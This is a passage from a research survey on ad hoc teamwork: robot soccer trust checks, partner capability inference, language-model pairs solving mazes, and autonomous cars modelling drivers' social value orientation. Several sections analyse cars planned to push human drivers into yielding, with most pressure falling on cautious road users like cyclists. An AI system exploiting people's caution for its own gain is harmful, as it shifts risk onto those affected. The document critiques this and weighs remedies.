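B-Human, the team that dominated the 2026 season, had a check for this in the drop-in games. Its robot compared its own sightings of the ball with the positions its teammates reported. If a teammate's reports matched several times within a set period, the robot trusted that teammate and took its position and intentions into account. A few matches are strong evidence, because on a field of 9 by 6 metres, a robot that reported random positions would come within half a metre of the ball only about 1.5% of the time. The check can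 still pass a robot that has confused the two ends of the field, if the ball is on the centre spot, or one that knows exactly where the ball is but cannot reach it.

UT Austin Villa wrote a similar check for the 3D league in 2013 but never used it at the event because no other team sent messages in the shared format. Genter and colleagues note that most such checks accept or reject everything a teammate reports. They recommend giving doubtful reports less weight instead.

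Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to infer what a partner can do. Their example is a person who always leaves the bulky objects to a household robot. The person may prefer this or may be unable to lift them, and only inability rules out plans in which the person carries something heavy.

Their method describes a partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent. After a task, the robot draws 500 possible lists and computes how the pair would have done the task under each one. It keeps the lists that produce behavior close to what it observed. If most of the lists it has kept mark an ability as present, the robot assumes the partner has it and plans the next task accordingly. Because the estimate describes the partner rather than the task, the robot can reuse it when the pair does something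 new.

In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the robot's estimates of what its partner could do were almost entirely correct after five tasks. The partner had to correct about three-quarters of the robot's actions at first, but that share fell below 5% with a partner that could do little and below 30% with one that could do most things. In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the estimates were about 80% correct after five tasks, and the robot gave its partner fewer impossible jobs. But two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct the robot about as often as before. Even when the robot knows that both cooks can chop and serve, the two still have to settle who does which.

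Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 225 games of Overcooked, with certain actions blocked. People rarely followed the single plan the method computed for each list, so the method rejected nearly every list. A second version computes up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them resembles what the person did. For the three kinds of partner, this reduced the share of wrong estimates from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27%.

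For the first and third kinds of partner, the improved method barely beat simply assuming that the partner could do everything. Each lacked three of the ten abilities, so that assumption would have been wrong about 30% of the abilities. Tisnikar and colleagues worked from recordings, so no robot has yet used these estimates to help a person.

### Strangers that can talk

Language models can explain themselves to a partner in ordinary words, which should make it easier to work with a stranger. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 models. Each model first solved mazes alone and then with a copy of itself.

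The mazes were 6 × 6 grids, and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. Each partner received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The partners had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns, but could communicate however they liked. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route. A pair's score was

(a − b)/a,

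where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stopped two steps short in an eight-step maze scored 0.75.

Most models scored above 0.5 when working alone with the full map, and half were nearly perfect. About a third did clearly worse when they received the same maze as two half-hidden maps. Almost all of them did worse still when working in pairs. The table shows how some of them did when paired with a copy of themselves.

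| Model | Mean score | Mazes solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini could solve such mazes alone, so its trouble was working with a partner. In its opening messages, it explained the map symbols but didn't propose a way to name the cells, whereas o3 began by setting out a coordinate system and asking for the information it lacked. Without a shared system, misunderstandings can go unnoticed. In one conversation, one copy of Grok-3 gave the row first and the other the column. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way.

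When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 tended to adopt its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it. The message gave them a convention, much as a locker-room agreement does for a soccer team. It couldn't have given them the route, because o3 had seen only half the map.

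Models didn't always do best when paired with a copy of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation, but 0.48 with its own copy. The two copies sometimes kept confirming the last move instead of proposing the next one. At other times they split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't track, so their score is probably too low.

The comparison between solo and paired scores isn't entirely fair either. A model working alone could review and correct its whole route before submitting it, while a pair's moves counted as soon as both partners agreed. The copies had also never practised the task together. The experiment therefore measures how much scores drop when partners coordinate without a prior agreement, not how much a practised team loses when its members are split up. The drop may be smaller for newer models, since GPT-5 scored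 almost as well in pairs as alone, even in 10 × 10 mazes.

### An experiment that separates teamwork from skill

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, propose a way to make the same separation in soccer. They first have teams made up entirely of one player's copies play each other, which shows how strong each player is. From those results they calculate how a player's mixed teams should do on average:

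expected goal difference = (sum of its goal differences against the other players) / (K(N − 1)),

where N is the number of players in the test and K the number on each side. The player's teamwork score is the actual goal difference of its mixed teams minus this expected one. Suppose there are ten players and five on each side, and that five copies of one player beat five copies of any other by an average of 1 goal. A single copy should then be worth 9/(5 × 9), or 0.2 goals, to a mixed team. If its mixed teams win by only 0.05, its teamwork score is −0.15.

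The researchers tested the method on ten simulated players whose skill and teamwork they had set. There were five top walking speeds, with two versions of the player at each speed. The considerate version left the ball to a teammate who was closer. The crowding version went for the ball anyway, unless the closer teammate was a copy of itself. The two versions therefore played identically in a team of copies and differed only when they had other teammates. The table shows results for the fastest and slowest players after 1,260 mixed games.

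| Player | Expected goal difference | Actual goal difference | Teamwork score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest, considerate | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.021 |
| Fastest, crowding | 0.183 | 0.109 | −0.074 |
| Slowest, considerate | −0.174 | −0.055 | 0.119 |
| Slowest, crowding | −0.174 | −0.196 | −0.022 |

The fastest crowding player ranked above three of the five considerate players by goal difference alone, but every considerate player ranked above every crowding one by teamwork score. Crowding worsened a team's results by about 0.15 goals per game on average, while a considerate player walking at 60% of full speed worsened them by about 0.26.

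However, the scores favour weak players, and when the players' speeds varied more, a slow crowding player rose above several considerate ones in the scores. MacAlpine and Stone correct for this by adding players that run the same program at different speeds and adjusting the scores so that these added players all score the same.

Under the corrected method, the researchers' own UT Austin Villa had the best teamwork score of the ten entrants in the 2015 3D challenge. FUT-K was the second-strongest player but had a negative teamwork score. Most of the players with low scores before the correction got in their teammates' way when they went for the ball. Skill still mattered a great deal, since ranking the entrants by expected goal difference gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual goal difference (rank correlation of about 0.90).

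The method can't show how much of a trained team's strength comes from teamwork, because it treats everything a team of copies does well as individual skill. If five copies win because they share an excellent rule for dividing up the field, the method counts the rule as individual skill, then lowers the player's score when the rule fails with unfamiliar teammates.

A fuller experiment would test each program alone in drills such as reaching and kicking a ball, in a team of copies, among strangers, and among strangers who all share one simple rule for who takes the ball. NAO robots would suit this well because any team's software runs on the same body. The drills would measure individual skill, and comparing the results with copies and with strangers would show how much performance drops when teammates are unfamiliar. If the simple rule recovered most of that loss, the players had mainly lacked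 an agreement. If it didn't, distrust or slow adaptation would be a more likely cause.

In the 3D simulator, a player's goal difference varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so reliably detecting the harm from crowding would take over 900 games for each version of a player. But the NAO robots played only 38 drop-in games in three years.

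## When the agents' interests partly conflict

Robots on the same side of a drop-in soccer match all want their side to score. Two drivers at a merge both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather the other braked. A robot that understands the other driver can use that understanding to accommodate the driver or to get its own way. Some drivers would yield willingly, so the robot first has to find out how much the driver cares about others.

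### How much weight a driver gives to others

In the gap example, the other agent has so far minimised only its own cost. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, drop that assumption with a measure from psychology called social value orientation, or SVO. It describes how someone trades their own reward against another person's, and it takes the form of an angle φ. The person maximises

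cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward.

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver (45°) gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruistic one (90°) counts only the other's. A competitive driver (−45°) wants their own reward to exceed the other's by as much as possible. Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which about half of people were prosocial and about 40% egoistic.

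With g = θ = 1, an agent at the gap that weighs the two costs this way has the best reply

v = 1 − u(1 + tan φ)/2.

If the robot drives at 0.8, an egoistic agent drives at 0.6, a prosocial one at 0.2 and a competitive one at 1. A robot that sees the agent drive at 0.4 can infer that tan φ = 0.5, so φ is about 27°. But the angle φ has the same effect as adding tan φ to θ. A prosocial agent with θ = 1 therefore drives exactly like an egoistic agent with θ = 2, even though the egoistic agent slows down only because it worries more about arriving together.

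Schwarting and colleagues learn drivers' reward functions from highway recordings in advance, so while driving, the car only has to estimate the other driver's angle. It computes the equilibrium for a range of angles and favours those whose predicted paths are closest to what the driver does. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were affecting each other.

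The main test used 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a method in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed SVO for each encounter | 0.821 |
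| Game with an SVO that the car keeps re-estimating | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% reduction in squared error, which means the typical error in distance fell by only about 13%. Most of the gain came from accounting for drivers' social value orientation (SVO), since the game model that assumed egoistic drivers was barely better than the baseline.

It's less clear that the angle measures a lasting preference. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic after two seconds, prosocial after five, when the driver dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. An angle that changes this fast may only summarize what the driver is doing at the moment, which would weaken the main argument for explicit inference. A fixed angle still reduced the error by 18%, but finding the best one seems to require observing the whole encounter.

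Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). Haste could produce the same result, since drivers whose lane is about to end have a reason to hurry. Suppose an egoistic agent at the gap is late and would drive at 1.2 if it were alone. With the robot at 0.8, it drives at 0.8 too. A robot that assumes g = 1 infers an angle of −27° and mistakes the late agent for a competitive one.

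SVO remains in use. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) uses it to model drivers' interactions, and *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a car's planning goals.

### Whether to join in at all

Interests can also differ without clashing. If one robot in an orchard has the goal of collecting apples and the other oranges, neither is in the other's way, but the first wastes time if it waits for help with a heavy crate of apples. Research on ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that cooperating is worthwhile. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) have the agent decide whether to cooperate. One of the agent's goals is worth pursuing if the agent can reach it alone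 or find a teammate who shares it.

In one game, two agents move around a grid. Each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, and an agent can collect the reward only if its partner comes to the same corner. The centre is worth 0.2 and needs no partner. An agent should therefore try for a corner worth 1 to it if it estimates a more than 20% chance that its partner will join it there. The other game is a foraging task with three kinds of fruit, some of which take two agents to collect.

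The GRILL method learns in two stages. It first uses recordings of other agents to group their behaviour by goal, without goal labels, and learns how to pursue each goal. It then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose. The stages are separate because everyone picks an apple in much the same way, but whether an apple is worth picking depends on who is there and what they want.

In the foraging game, GRILL earned more than three other methods whether the partners shared all, some or none of their goals, and it chose worthwhile goals over 90% of the time. But when cooperation was possible, it worked alone too often, slightly more often than the other methods did. In the corner game, every method did much worse when the partners shared no goals, because the agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. A standard reinforcement learning agent chose the centre less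 than 30% of the time.

Uncertainty about the partner doesn't explain these mistakes. Each agent displayed a noisy signal of its goals, with a variance of 0.05 around a true value of 0 or 1, so a reading would fall on the wrong side of 0.5 only about 1% of the time. When Taylor-Davies and colleagues raised the variance to 1 in the foraging game, which brings that figure to 31%, learning about the partner from its behaviour became important. A version of GRILL that also learned to predict its partner's actions earned 95.2% more than the version that didn't, compared with 5.5% more at the original noise level and 142.6% more with no signal at all.

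The experiments had only two agents, and both could see the whole grid. The signal was noisy, but the agents could not fake it, so neither could gain by pretending to want something else.

### Planning for the other agent to give way

A robot that can predict how someone will respond can choose its own action to get the response it wants. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues does this by calculating how the driver's best reply shifts when the car changes its plan. At the gap with g = θ = 1, the other agent's best reply is 1 − u/2, so it slows by half as much as the robot speeds up. The robot's cost, (u − 1)² + uv, then changes with its speed at a rate of

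[2(u − 1) + v] + u × (−1/2).

The part in brackets is the direct effect, and the rest is the effect of the other agent slowing down. At the equilibrium, where both drive at 2/3, the direct effect is zero, so the robot would gain nothing by speeding up if the other agent's speed were fixed. The second part is −1/3, so the robot gains by speeding up once it accounts for the other agent slowing down in response. It keeps gaining until u = 1, where the two parts cancel and the other agent has slowed to 0.5.

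The robot's cost is now 0.5 and the other agent's is 0.75, as in the earlier calculation. Compared with the equilibrium, the robot has lowered its own cost by about 0.06 and raised the other agent's by 0.19, three and a half times as much.

The robot also takes a risk by driving at 1. If the other agent keeps driving at 1, the robot's loss is 1, compared with 0.78 if it had driven at 2/3. Of these two speeds, 1 is better only if the robot assigns a probability of more than 80% to the other agent giving way.

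Sadigh and colleagues tested whether real people respond as the planner expects. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple driving simulator. In the control condition, the autonomous car tried to drive fast and avoid collisions. In the other condition, its reward function also rewarded it for affecting the human driver in one of three ways: making them slow down, change lanes (the autonomous car blocked two lanes at once to prompt this) or go first at an intersection. All three effects were statistically significant. The drivers' behavior changed in the intended direction, but not exactly as the model predicted.

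The results show that a car can influence drivers in this way, but the study's hypothesis covered only whether the car would produce the intended effect, not how much this would burden the drivers or whether they would tolerate it for long. In the first scenario, the car slowed the driver down only because its reward function rewarded this. The planner also assumes that the driver correctly anticipates the car's next moves and chooses the best response to them. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that this model would fail with an adversary.

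### Who bears the cost

An autonomous car that doesn't try to influence other drivers may never get to turn left in dense traffic, because it waits for every oncoming vehicle to pass. Timid driving can also be dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers rear-ended the autonomous car in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they hadn't expected. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes manoeuvres planned with this influence in mind as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

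Influence can also benefit other people. The car that backs up at an intersection ends a standoff by letting the human go first. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes that autonomous cars nudge human drivers into the lanes and order that let the most traffic through.

The objection is that a planner that minimises only its own cost puts the most pressure on the people with the most to fear. With g = 1, a robot that commits first should drive at 1/(2 − θ), as long as the other agent doesn't have to stop altogether. The table shows the outcome for four values of θ.

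| θ | Robot's speed | Other agent's speed | Robot's cost | Other agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The robot is most careful with an agent that doesn't mind arriving at the same time and least careful with one that strongly wants to avoid it. In the last row, the robot drives faster than it would on an empty road because the extra speed makes the other agent slow down even more. A cyclist probably has a higher θ than a truck driver, so a planner like this would give way to the truck but pressure the cyclist into slowing down.

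In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out that everyday driving constantly shifts risk from one road user to another, and that braking whenever in doubt doesn't settle how to share it. In their representative survey in Germany, participants preferred manoeuvres that differed significantly from those that merely avoid collisions, and were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users. These results suggest that people wouldn't want a car to put a cyclist at greater risk to save its passenger a few seconds, though they may be more generous in a survey than when choosing a car.

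### Hiding and misstating objectives

Dafoe and colleagues generalize the objection, arguing that some of the capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce others, and that it may be hard to stop an agent that is learning one kind from learning the other. For example, the robot at the gap needs the same estimate of θ whether it makes room for someone or pushes them aside.

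Agents that expect a robot to use its model against them have a reason to mislead it. Suppose the robot infers θ from the other agent's speed and then plays its best reply. Both start at a speed of 2/3. If the other agent drives at 1 instead, the robot infers that θ = 0 and slows to 1/2 from then on. The bluff raises the other agent's cost by 0.11 the first time and lowers it by 0.06 in each later encounter. It breaks even after two later encounters and reduces the agent's total cost from the third. Meanwhile, the robot's cost rises from 0.56 to 0.75, although it has responded correctly to everything it saw.

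People can easily exploit a robot known to avoid conflict, even without bluffing. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* proposes that people will take advantage of a cautious automated vehicle if they think the gain outweighs the consequences of breaking social rules. The study had participants deliver pizza in a virtual city, and varied the type of vehicle, the urgency of the delivery and the social pressure on participants. Seeing others break the rules should make people bolder, while conformity and the threat of punishment should hold them back. If that is right, how well a cautious robot fares depends partly on the other people on the street.

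Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who benefits from seeming stubborn can claim to be. Dafoe and colleagues suggest relying on costly signals, which are actions that require too great a sacrifice to fake. Backing up at an intersection is one example, since a driver who meant to go first would be unlikely to give up the ground and time. Driving at 1 during the bluff is also a costly signal, but the sacrifice is small enough for an agent with θ = 1 to make.

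### Keeping influence in check

The simplest remedy is to give the robot an SVO of its own, so that it takes the other agent's reward into account. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but that the car could also become more competitive while merging, or a user could choose the setting. The table shows the outcomes at the gap when g = θ = 1, both agents know each other's settings, and neither moves first.

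| Robot | Other agent | Speeds | Robot's cost | Other agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | Egoistic | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Competitive | Egoistic | 1 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Competitive | Competitive | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prosocial | Egoistic | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both agents are prosocial, any speeds that add up to 1 form an equilibrium, and the last row shows only one of them. A prosocial robot that meets an egoistic agent stops, which gives the lowest possible total cost, but the robot bears all of it. An owner who cares only about their own journey would do better to choose the competitive setting, which produces the same speeds as committing first. If every owner did so, the result would be the third row, so a welfare term that owners can switch off offers little protection against that outcome.

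Robots that each serve their own owner can get a poor result even when nobody chooses a competitive setting. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood describe two cars choosing between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. Each loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation and distinguish it from a failure of control, in which a car doesn't do what its passenger wants.

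Commitments that others can check might protect both sides. If both agents at the gap could bind themselves to drive at half speed, each would have a cost of 0.5. The robot would be as well off as when it pushed through first, and the other agent's cost would be 0.25 lower. But without a binding commitment, each would be tempted to speed up to 0.75, which lowers its own cost to 0.44 and raises the other's to 0.63. Dafoe and colleagues give a similar example from a car park. A driver waiting for a space would let the cars behind squeeze past if their drivers could promise not to take the space.

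Repeated meetings can replace a formal promise. If cheating once means returning to the equilibrium for good, the cheater gains 0.06 now and loses nearly as much in every later encounter, so the prospect of two more meetings is enough to deter it. Two drivers rarely meet again, but cars that run the same company's software could earn a shared reputation. The deterrent fails if both sides know which meeting will be the last. Neither has a reason to keep its word in that meeting, so neither has a reason to do so in the one before, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma to show that agents who think further ahead about each other may cooperate less.

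Agents can also use commitments as threats. Sourbut and colleagues note that an agent can benefit from giving up options in advance, because this may force an opponent to back down. A robot that could prove it will never slow below a speed of 1 would gain an advantage over every egoistic agent it met. Whoever checks such commitments would therefore also have to decide which ones to permit.

Designers could instead limit the cost that the robot's plan imposes on other agents, but they would have to choose a baseline for that cost. If the other agent at the gap must be no worse off than at the equilibrium, the robot can drive at a speed of up to 2/3. If the baseline is an empty road, the robot can't move until the other agent has gone. The speed that meets the limit also depends on the robot's estimate of θ. If the robot drives at 2/3 because it estimates that θ = 1, but θ is really 1.2, the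 other agent's cost is 0.64, which is above the limit of 0.56. To stay within that limit for any θ up to 1.2, the robot would have to slow to a speed of 0.56.
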